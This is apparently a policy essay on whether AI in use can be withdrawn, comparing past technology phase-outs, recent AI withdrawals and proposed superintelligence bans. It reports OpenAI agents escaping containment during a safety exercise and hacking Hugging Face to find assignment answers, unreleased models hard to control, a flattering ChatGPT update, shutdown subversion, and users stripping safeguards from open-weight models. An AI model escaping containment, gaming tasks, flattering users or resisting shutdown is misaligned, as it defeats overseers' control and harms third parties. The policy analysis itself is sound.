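| How long did it take? | 9 years in rich countries, 23 in developing ones | About 50 years | 35 years between the two rules, and up to 12 more for some plants | Four years allowed for stocks; clearance continues | 23 years |
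| What remained? | Old equipment; HFCs | Aviation fuel; lead in dust | Asbestos in buildings | Mines in the ground; non-members' stocks | Radioactive waste |
| Was it reversed? | No, despite some illegal production | No | The first rule was, in 1991 | By five states in 2025–2026 | Briefly, in 2010; Sweden and Belgium repealed theirs |

These cases show that societies can withdraw a technology in wide use, so premise 2 is wrong if it means that only an early ban can succeed. They do support the weaker version, that an early ban is easier. Most of the withdrawals took decades, and the American asbestos rule partly failed because the products were still on sale.

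Researchers cannot yet say in general when a phase-out will work. Rinscheid, Trencher and Rosenbloom, writing in the same collection as Newman, review 868 academic papers on phase-outs and find no widely accepted theory. But certain conditions recur in these five cases, and AI meets only some of them.

In every case people could point to a harm, and in most cases it had already happened. CFCs are a partial exception, because governments agreed on the first cuts before the science was settled and before most of the predicted damage had occurred. That should encourage people who want action on AI before a disaster, but those governments already knew about the Antarctic ozone hole. Germany planned to close its reactors before Fukushima, but the accident kept the plan from being postponed. Nothing comparable has happened with AI, and experts still disagree about how likely the worst outcomes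 are.

Withdrawal was also easier when some powerful companies could gain from it. DuPont had replacements to sell, and carmakers that had fitted catalytic converters needed unleaded petrol. Octel did not stand to gain, and it resisted for decades. A few companies make the most capable AI models, so regulators would have few firms to deal with, as they did with CFCs. But these companies might resist as Octel did unless they had something else to sell.

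Governments can also compensate the people who lose money when a technology is withdrawn. When the United States ended its support for tobacco growers, it gave them about $3 billion over ten years. McDowall cites a survey in which 73% of tobacco farmers said they would support higher cigarette taxes if the money helped them to leave the business. Payments on that scale would mean little to AI's investors, since the largest cloud companies are spending more than 200 times as much in 2026 alone. Compensation might work better for the workers and towns that depend on data centres, and their complaints would probably win more sympathy than those of investors.

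Rivals were a serious problem for the mine ban, because Russia gained something from keeping its mines. They were only a minor problem for the ozone treaty, since a country that kept CFCs lost trade and gained no military advantage over its neighbours. AI is closer to mines in this respect. Countries that agreed to limit AI could still copy the ozone treaty's trade measures by refusing to sell advanced chips to countries that did not, if the main chipmaking countries took part in the agreement.

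A technology is easier to withdraw if users must keep buying it. Petrol burns and refrigerants leak, so a halt to production gradually ends their use. AI models do not wear out, and once a developer has released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, people can keep using their copies indefinitely. But the chips that run them do wear out, so regulators who wanted to imitate the CFC phase-out would do better to limit the supply of chips than the supply of existing models.

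AI would also be easier to bring back. German utilities have been dismantling their reactors, so restarting nuclear power there would take years of construction. A company that withdrew a model but kept a copy could restore it as soon as the law allowed, if it still had the computers to run it. Koretsky and colleagues observe that once a decline has gone far enough, it can be reversed only at high cost, if at all. A rollback of AI might not reach that point for a long time.

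### What could replace a general AI model

The biggest difference between AI and most of these technologies is that they had a substitute. Rinscheid and colleagues distinguish phase-outs that replace one part of a system from those that transform the whole system. The papers on ozone in their review discuss only replacement. A new refrigerator kept food just as cold with a different chemical, so its owner did not need to know which one it used.

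Chemists could replace CFCs because they could separate the useful property from the harmful one. CFCs destroy ozone because they carry chlorine high into the atmosphere. A refrigerant does not need chlorine to cool food, so chemists could look for one without it. With a general AI model, the same ability can be both useful and dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or help a criminal exploit them, so a replacement that did all the same work might be just as dangerous.

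There are three plausible substitutes, each with a different drawback. An older or deliberately weakened general model would be closest to a replacement refrigerant, because users could keep doing most of what they do now. Anthropic's scaled-back version of Mythos was an attempt at something like this. Such a model would work as a substitute if only the most capable models are dangerous, but users would lose whatever the stronger model did better and would be tempted to go back to it.

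Narrow systems, each built for one job, could also replace a general model. The insurance company from the earlier example could use a program that assesses claims but cannot write software or plan a cyberattack. Manufacturers replaced asbestos in a similar way, with one material in brakes and another in roofing, and it took them decades. Many of the jobs people give a general model are too rare or too varied for anyone to build a separate system for each.

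The last substitute for AI is people using the software they had before. Judging by surveys from early 2026, most firms could probably still go back to this. But as companies lose the staff who know how to do the work, withdrawing AI would increasingly mean going without that work, whereas changing refrigerants let people keep refrigeration.

None of these substitutes would satisfy someone who wants AI because it can do what people cannot. But governments do not need a perfect substitute to give up a technology. Finland gave up its mines with only partial substitutes and kept to that decision for 14 years. How much worse a substitute can be before users and governments go back to the original depends partly on how dangerous they think the original is.

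Regulators might also withdraw one AI product and leave the industry much as it was. Koretsky and colleagues describe how the ban on the insecticide DDT helped to stabilise the use of pesticides in general, because it removed the most notorious one. Withdrawing a particularly harmful chatbot could have a similar effect by persuading the public that the problem had gone away. That would be a rollback, but it would offer little reassurance to people who worry about AI as a whole.

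### Which withdrawals people remember

Anyone who searches for precedents is likely to find the Montreal Protocol first. Rinscheid and colleagues found that 42% of academic papers on phase-outs published between 1976 and 2005 were about ozone-depleting substances. That share fell to 7% for 2016 to 2021, but only because interest in fossil fuels and other targets grew so much. Kerr and Winskel (2022), in *Have we been here before?*, warn that comparisons with past phase-outs tend to be partial and anecdotal. Such comparisons may reassure people that a problem is familiar without telling them much about it.

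A list of famous successes leaves out attempts that failed. The United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920 and legalised it again in 1933, after many people had kept drinking. Drinkers would accept no substitute for alcohol, and they could make it at home. Regulators of open-weight models might face a similar problem, since people can run these models on their own computers.

Such a list also leaves out technologies that nobody seriously tried to withdraw. Governments have known for decades that cigarettes kill, and they have taxed and restricted them, but almost none has banned them. The United States subsidised tobacco farming for decades while trying to reduce smoking. Governments are more likely to attempt a phase-out when a substitute already exists or is expected soon. Even if most attempts succeeded, the success rate would overstate the chance of withdrawing a technology that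 has no good substitute.

Judgements about these cases also depend on when they are made. In 1992 the asbestos ban would have counted as a failure, and in 2020 the mine ban would have looked secure in Europe. Both judgements would now need revising, and the verdict on Germany's reactors may change too.

There is some bias in the other direction, because successful withdrawals can be too dull to remember. The Montreal Protocol covers nearly 100 substances, and most people could name one or two. Governments have also restricted various flame retardants, pesticides and uses of mercury with little public attention. Adding these cases would make the list of successful withdrawals much longer. But most of them involve chemicals that industry could replace, so they are little evidence of whether people would give up something they could not easily replace.

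## Attempts to withdraw AI already in use

Governments and companies have withdrawn several AI systems that people were using, some within hours, and a few later came back. Who holds copies of the model largely determines how quickly a system can be withdrawn and whether anyone can be sure it is gone.

### Who holds the copies

Most people use hosted models, which run on computers that the provider owns or rents. A question to ChatGPT goes to a data centre and only the answer comes back, so if OpenAI switches off a model there, everyone loses it at once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began to reverse it three days later. A provider can also bring a model back, so anyone who wants one withdrawn permanently has to trust the provider or inspect its computers.

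The developer of an open-weight model can stop distributing it but cannot delete the copies on other people's machines, and those people can pass their copies on. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. People in Italy could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models and run them on their own computers.

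Open-weight models also limit what a company can achieve by holding back a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that by September 2026 an American developer had found an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu to be comparable to Mythos at building cyberattacks. Users can remove that model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

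A model built into other software is also hard to remove because the software may stop working properly without it. A shop might use a program that reads customers' complaints, sends each one to the right department and drafts a reply. The shop's programmers would have written instructions to suit one model, and may have trained that model further on the shop's records. To remove it, they would have to find every program that uses it, choose another model, rewrite the instructions and test the result, since the new model may sort the same complaint differently. If the shop bought the program from a supplier that does not name the model inside, the shop may not know it has anything to remove.

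A company that never publishes a model's weights can still lose control of some copies, as developers of open-weight models do. The Pentagon ran Claude, Anthropic's main model, on systems that Anthropic could not reach. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not alter Claude or shut it down there.

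### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training models on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy. The regulator set out conditions for lifting the order, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published more about its use of data, given people a way to object to that use, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age.

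The block gave researchers a rare chance to study the sudden loss of an AI system. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. They also found more interest in tools that disguise a user's location, which suggests that some people got round the block. Their later paper, which covered many more programmers, found that experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. The evidence therefore does not show a large overall loss of productivity, although it comes from a time when few firms had reorganised their work around AI.

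### South Korea's AI textbooks

In March 2025 South Korean schools began using digital textbooks that adapted lessons in mathematics, English and computing to each pupil. The government had wanted to make them compulsory, but after opposition from teachers and parents it let schools choose, and about a third took part. On 4 August the National Assembly reclassified the books as supplementary material, which let schools keep using them but ended the funding that came with official textbook status. By the autumn the number of schools using them had roughly halved. Schools that gave them up went back to relying on the printed textbooks they had kept using alongside the digital ones.

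The Assembly had passed a similar bill in December 2024, before any pupil had used the books, but the acting president vetoed it. The later law succeeded, even though the books had reached classrooms, because voters had since elected a president from the party that opposed them. In this case a change of government mattered more than whether the technology was already in use. Withdrawal was also easier because schools had used the books for only one term and had little to undo. Publishers had invested heavily and objected, but they could not prevent the change.

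### Facebook's face recognition

Facebook's owner, Meta, announced in November 2021 that it would shut down the system that recognised people in users' photos and suggested their names. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had switched it on. Meta promised to delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and uncertain regulation, and it had recently agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit in Illinois over the same feature. Most users lost little, because they could still label photos by hand, but Facebook's automatic photo descriptions for blind users could no longer name the people in them.

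Meta gave up that use of face recognition but kept the ability to build similar tools. In October 2024 it began testing face recognition again, to catch fraudulent advertisements that show celebrities and to help people recover locked accounts. It extended both uses to Britain and the European Union in 2025. These uses are narrower than the old one, and Meta says it deletes the face data after each comparison. Deleting the templates would be the hardest part of the 2021 withdrawal to reverse, because Meta would need to collect a billion people's face data again.

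### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed the model GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. It first did so on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and withdrew several older models without notice. Many users complained that GPT-5 seemed colder, and some had come to treat GPT-4o as a friend or partner. OpenAI restored it to paying customers within days. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That was probably hundreds of thousands of people. Users again organised petitions and protests, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

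GPT-5 could do most of what GPT-4o did, and much of it better, but it was a poor substitute in the eyes of people who were attached to GPT-4o's manner. OpenAI had newer models to offer, so it could reduce the opposition by waiting until most users had moved to them. A government that wanted people to move to a weaker model would find it harder to persuade them, and might have to resist their complaints for years.

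### The order against Anthropic

The best-documented attempt to remove an AI model from a large organisation began with a dispute over contract terms. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to drop those two restrictions.

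On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to do so. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop doing any business with it.

Civilian agencies acted quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of the order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Three days after the order, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it did not yet know how much of its work relied on Claude.

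The Pentagon took much longer. In March its chief information officer set a 180-day deadline, which fell around 1 September. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors in July to find and remove all Anthropic products by that date, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). By 11 September the Pentagon was still moving its classified work to other models and expected to finish by October, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

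The Pentagon stopped using Claude more than a month after its deadline, according to *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic y nadie explica* (Qué!, 2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing a BBC report, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several military systems. One was Maven, a data platform run by Palantir that used Claude to sort and analyse intelligence. Meanwhile, the Pentagon expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

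An office that used Claude as a chatbot could block it in an afternoon, while the Pentagon needed about seven months to remove it from larger systems. Contractors' trade associations told the California court that some members would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competing model to keep serving the US Food and Drug Administration.

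Courts have reached different conclusions about whether the government acted lawfully. Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. The ruling still allows agencies to drop Claude for lawful reasons.

Anthropic challenged a separate designation, made under a different law, before a federal appeals court in Washington. The court upheld it two to one on 25 September, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The majority accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from doing military work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according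 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

Trump's order applied only to Anthropic, so agencies could keep using other companies' AI. In April, after Lin had suspended the order, news reports cited in the later ruling indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos. The Pentagon wanted a supplier that would impose fewer restrictions, so its experience is good evidence about the work of replacing one model with another but little evidence about whether an army would give up such models altogether.

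### Chinese models in American products

Two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, think the United States may soon have to remove AI on a larger scale. On 20 November 2026 they published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that if these models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

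In the foreword to the report, the chairmen base this warning on older technologies. Small American phone companies kept buying cheap network equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE after a congressional committee called it a threat in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" the equipment. The chairmen see the same pattern beginning in AI, but they write that replacing the models themselves can take "months of work".

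The companies they investigated also described a faster withdrawal than the removal of Huawei's equipment. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but said it could replace most of the others almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb uses customised versions of the Chinese company Alibaba's models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls. Those figures show heavy use, but not how difficult the models would be to replace.

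Finding the models could be harder than replacing them. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned of this only when an independent developer worked it out. DoorDash and Airbnb paid the Chinese developers nothing, so their use of the models would not show up in spending records. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes the adoption of open models as inherently hard to measure, because people can run them on their own machines. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would make later removal easier.

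The removal of Huawei equipment is therefore only a partial guide to withdrawing AI. A model can be much harder for an inspector to find than a radio on a mast, but a company may be able to replace it without sending engineers to change any equipment. Withdrawal across the whole economy may still take years, especially if many firms do not know which models they use, although the evidence from DoorDash alone would suggest a shorter time.

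The chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to develop American open-weight models as replacements. Like the Pentagon, they want to change suppliers. If they succeeded, American companies might rely on open-weight models even more than they do now.

### How the law treats existing systems

Lawmakers who write general rules for AI have to decide whether the rules apply to systems people already use. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, that depends on the risk.

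Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits a short list of practices, and since 2 February 2025 it has applied to systems already in use as well as new ones. An employer that had been using software to infer workers' emotions from their voices had to stop, unless the software served a medical or safety purpose. The article also bans some forms of social scoring and the building of face-recognition databases from images scraped indiscriminately from the internet. These bans withdraw particular uses of a technology, so a call centre may still be able to analyse customers' emotions with software that it may not use on its staff.

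Article 111 is much more lenient toward existing "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The Act permits these systems but sets requirements on data quality, human oversight and other matters. In the Act as passed, a system on the market before 2 August 2026 is exempt from those requirements until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them. A private company, however, could keep an old recruitment program indefinitely, while a competitor that bought a new one would need a compliant product. The exemption spares existing users a sudden change, but it also gives them a reason to avoid improving old software.

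General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own transition period. Developers that released a model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet the Act's requirements for such models. The European Commission does not expect them to retrain an old model where that is impossible.

In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to amend the Act. They postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. The cut-off in Article 111 moves with those dates, so more systems will count as existing ones. The negotiators allowed this extra time for software that firms find useful, but they acted faster against uses that hardly anyone would defend. They added to Article 5 a ban on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without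 their consent, or images of child sexual abuse, and gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply.

The Act also distinguishes withdrawing a system, which stops further supply, from recalling it, which means getting it back from customers or disabling it. The Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to do either, and can fine a developer that refuses. The developer of an open-weight model could stop offering it for download, but would have no practical way to recall copies already downloaded.

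American regulators have sometimes gone further against individual companies. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models that it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, after the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Deleting a model is harder to reverse than switching it off, but it works only if the company holds all the copies.

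### What people could still use

These cases show that governments can withdraw AI that people are already using, contrary to the simplest version of the usual reply. Italy did so for four weeks, and the Pentagon removed a model that its intelligence analysts relied on. But in both cases people could turn to other AI. The Italian order did not cover Microsoft's chatbot, which used a model from OpenAI, and the Pentagon had three other large American suppliers.

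If Congress had instead told the Pentagon to give up every general-purpose model, the engineers who removed Claude from Maven would have had nothing similar to put in its place. The Pentagon would have had to use older software, hire more analysts or process less intelligence. Seven months might not have been enough to hire and train the analysts, and commanders would have worried about what rival armies were doing with AI in the meantime.

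Facebook and South Korea each removed an AI function without replacing it with another AI system. Both had an easy alternative, since people could type a friend's name under a photo and teachers still had printed books. Neither case involved a model that people used for hundreds of different tasks. No government has yet tried a long ban on all general-purpose models in one country or industry, which would be a closer test.

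## The case that limits on future AI systems are preemptive

People who campaign against superintelligence seldom ask anyone to stop using the AI they already have. They want governments to ban something that does not exist yet. No firm has reorganised its work around superintelligence and no army relies on it, so a ban would not take away anything people already use. If campaigners are right that the present use of AI is no obstacle, superintelligence could be banned despite ChatGPT's billion users, just as blinding lasers were banned despite the use of laser rangefinders.

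Proponents of this position accept that timing matters, but they deny that the systems they want to limit are already in use, as premise 3 says of AI. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, relied on this distinction between existing AI and future systems when he introduced a bill against superintelligence in the British Parliament in September 2026. He said that AI promised vast benefits for science and medicine but that superintelligence "would not be a tool that we can leverage", according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

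Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban. If every government believed that nobody could control superintelligence, it would resemble blinding lasers, which few armies wanted. But a government that expects to control superintelligence will want it very much. Browne's argument depends on persuading governments that they could not control it, and starting early does not make that easier.

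### What the proposals would forbid

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, the shortest of the main proposals, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Browne and more than 800 other prominent figures. It leaves open what should happen to existing models and chips, so people could sign it while disagreeing about both.

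Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, show what such a prohibition might look like as a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt that could last decades. Their draft measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that the computers perform, and sets four rules:

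- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a new model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the training, and developers may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Developers may give a model that predates the agreement up to 10²³ FLOP of further training.

The draft also requires owners to keep any group of AI chips at a monitored site if its computing power exceeds that of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The authors chose this number to fit the limits on training. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level that requires approval, and about two years to perform 10²⁴, the level that is forbidden.

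On 23 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Cappelletti gives the bill little chance in a Republican Congress.

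Sobel's bill in Britain has poor prospects too. Private members' bills rarely become law, and the government will not support this one, although it is considering narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, titled the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Under it, anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops superintelligence in the United Kingdom could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

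| | Statement on Superintelligence | Draft agreement | Sanders–Casar bill | UK bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it forbid? | Developing superintelligence | Superintelligence, large training runs and research that leads towards it | Superintelligence permanently; advanced AI development for a time | Superintelligence and automated AI research |
| What does it permit? | Unspecified | Smaller training runs and AI for particular uses, such as self-driving cars | Advanced systems that the new department approves | AI development that follows set precautions |
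| What happens to existing models? | Unspecified | They stay in use, with limited further training | Developers must remove dangerous capabilities; any superintelligence must go | A minister can restrict them in an emergency |
| What happens to existing chips? | Unspecified | Large clusters go to monitored sites | No rule in the sponsors' summary | Suppliers record who uses them; courts can order their destruction after a conviction |

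In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a milder limit, writing that companies must "slow the pace" at which they improve their models and that progress "will still seem fast" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed, though Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping.

Amodei also listed agreements that governments might reach, from easiest to hardest. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes four: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing of models before release; a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself; and a substantial slowdown or pause in all AI development. The last might amount to a temporary freeze. But Amodei mainly asks for slower development, which is not a ban of any kind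 because companies would eventually build everything they would have built anyway.

### Definitions that cover current systems

A ban on superintelligence is preemptive only if its definition leaves out the systems people already use. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the American bill, includes any AI that shows "or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks. It does not specify whether the human is an average person or an expert, or how broad the range must be. Someone could reasonably argue that the best current models already match an average person at a broad range of mental tasks.

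The words "easily be modified" extend the definition further. They would stop a developer from evading the ban by switching off one ability before an inspection and restoring it afterwards. They might also bring a weakened model such as Anthropic's Fable 5 under the ban, if someone could easily restore what Anthropic had removed. The new department would supervise the destruction of anything that counted as superintelligence, so on a broad reading the bill would require a rollback of products in daily use, and a harsher one than most of the historical cases.

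Sanders and Casar probably do not intend this. Cappelletti describes their definition as covering a system that "exceeds" human ability, which is a higher standard than matching it. But *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office three weeks before the bill appeared, describes the ban as also covering systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". A model could have that ability and be far from superintelligent. According to the summary, the department would have developers remove that ability so they could keep the model.

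Supporters of a ban can answer that bad wording is easy to correct. Congress could delete "match", or exempt every model released before a certain date, much as the European Union's AI Act treats existing systems more leniently. Scher and colleagues use such a date, so the 50 to 100 models that already exceeded their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025 could stay in use. They add that governments could not have stopped people from running the open-weight ones anyway.

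An exemption for old models only partly protects their users. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit, so its maker could keep it but could not train another on that scale. Further training could use only 10²³ FLOP, 2.5% of the original amount. That might be enough to teach the model about recent events or a new programming language, but probably not to keep it competitive for decades.

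Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level of existing models because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 needed. The limit could therefore soon allow new models as capable as the existing ones it exempted. The draft restricts research on better methods partly to stop this improvement from continuing indefinitely.

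The British bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. This definition doesn't compare AI with people, so a model could be better than any human at chemistry, law and poetry and still fall outside it.

However, the bill also lists "precursor skills", such as carrying out cyberattacks and manipulating people into causing harm. Developing a system designed to be materially better at one of these skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence. A security firm that trained an existing model to find weaknesses in its clients' networks by breaking into them might commit a serious crime. If one of these skills had reached a dangerous level, a minister could also order a company to stop using a model for up to six months at a time, even if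 the company had broken no rule. The ban on superintelligence is preemptive, but the minister could use this emergency power to roll back particular models.

Amodei supports a similar power, although his own company, Anthropic, would be subject to it. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares advanced models to aircraft and argues that governments should test them and have their release "blocked or reversed" if they are unsafe. Aviation regulators can ground a type of aircraft without society giving up flying. Likewise, a power to withdraw individual models need not turn a ban on future systems into a rollback of AI in general.

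### Models that exist but are not on sale

On 24 November, after speaking to more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than any they have released. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, because the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the sources think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The models do not yet far surpass people in almost every field, but an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

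A ban on releasing such a model would still be preemptive because the public has never had it, but a ban on creating it would come too late. Lawmakers would have to decide whether its owner could keep it, and the proposals differ. The American bill would require its destruction if it counted as superintelligence, and the British one would make operating it a crime. Under the draft agreement, a company could keep running any model it had trained before the agreement took effect. Anthropic and OpenAI might then keep the most powerful models in the world for their own use, while nobody else could train a rival.

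Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to stop AI development before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control how people run that system as well as how they train its successors. Their draft concentrates on training, and they acknowledge that controls on running models would be more invasive.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 suggests that a model can do harm even while it stays inside a company. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".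 A law that regulated only products would not have prevented the attack.

Supporters of a ban can reply that only a few thousand people, all employees of its maker, could have come to rely on an unreleased model. The Pentagon likewise cancelled the rifle-mounted laser before any army unit depended on it. If the laser ban counts as preemptive, a ban on today's unreleased models could too.

But a model can go from prototype to wide use much faster than a weapon can. The US Army would have needed years to manufacture its lasers and train soldiers, whereas OpenAI could offer a finished model to a billion people in a day. Lawmakers may also not know that a model exists, since companies decide what to disclose about their internal work. To ban a system before people depend on it, lawmakers should therefore aim to have the rule in force before developers train it.

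### Chips, data centres and research

Banned systems would need the same equipment as permitted ones. A data centre can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions with an old one the next. To enforce a ban on training alone, inspectors must be able to tell which of the two the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors would at first need continual physical access to the machines. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, a cautious government would have to switch those chips off, and people who relied on existing models would lose some service.

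Some proposals do not separate present from future uses. In March 2026, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. Existing data centres could continue to operate, but some of the new ones would have run current models for a growing number of users, who might face higher prices or longer waits without them. In Britain, Sobel proposed an amendment that would let a minister shut down data centres in an AI emergency, as ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* explains. A shutdown would cut off anyone whose work ran in those data centres, whichever model had caused the emergency.

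Research also serves both present and future models, since a better training method can produce a more powerful model or one as good as today's for less money. Scher and colleagues would forbid much of this research because it would gradually make their limits on computing ineffective. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. The agreement would take away work these people do now, even though its purpose is to prevent something in the future.

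The British bill's ban on automated AI research would also affect an existing practice. Amodei reports that AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies. The bill would allow this if a person approved the aims and methods before each important stage. It would forbid companies to let AI agents choose their own experiments and improve a model without that approval. To the extent that companies in Britain already do this, the ban would roll back their current research methods, whether or not it is preemptive with regard to superintelligence.

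Limits on future AI systems could still be separated from limits on those already in use. Scher and colleagues would regulate what chips do, much as the laser treaty regulated what lasers were for. Under their draft, private companies would still own their data centres, and people whose chips had to move to a monitored site could keep using them remotely. They cite an estimate that secure ways to check remotely how a chip is used would take two to five years to develop. Halting large training runs would also free many chips to run existing models, which might make AI cheaper for users.

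Still, a treaty on AI would need inspections, which the laser treaty did not, and they would cover equipment that people use every day. In this respect, a ban on superintelligence would be more burdensome than the bans on lasers and cloning were, even if every current model stayed in service.

### Money already spent on future systems

Investors have already paid for some of the AI that a ban would forbid, because cloud companies have spent their money on data centres. Anthropic has also sold shares to the public, and their price presumably depends partly on what its future models might earn. A ban could make those shares fall on the day it was announced, long before the first forbidden model would have gone on sale.

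Suppose a company sells a model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It has borrowed $10 billion to build a data centre, where it plans to train a successor with 10²⁶ FLOP. It expects the successor to bring in $4 billion a year, and it owes its lenders $2 billion a year. Governments then forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The company's customers keep the model they have, so nobody loses an ability they were using. The rule is preemptive with regard to what the successor could have done.

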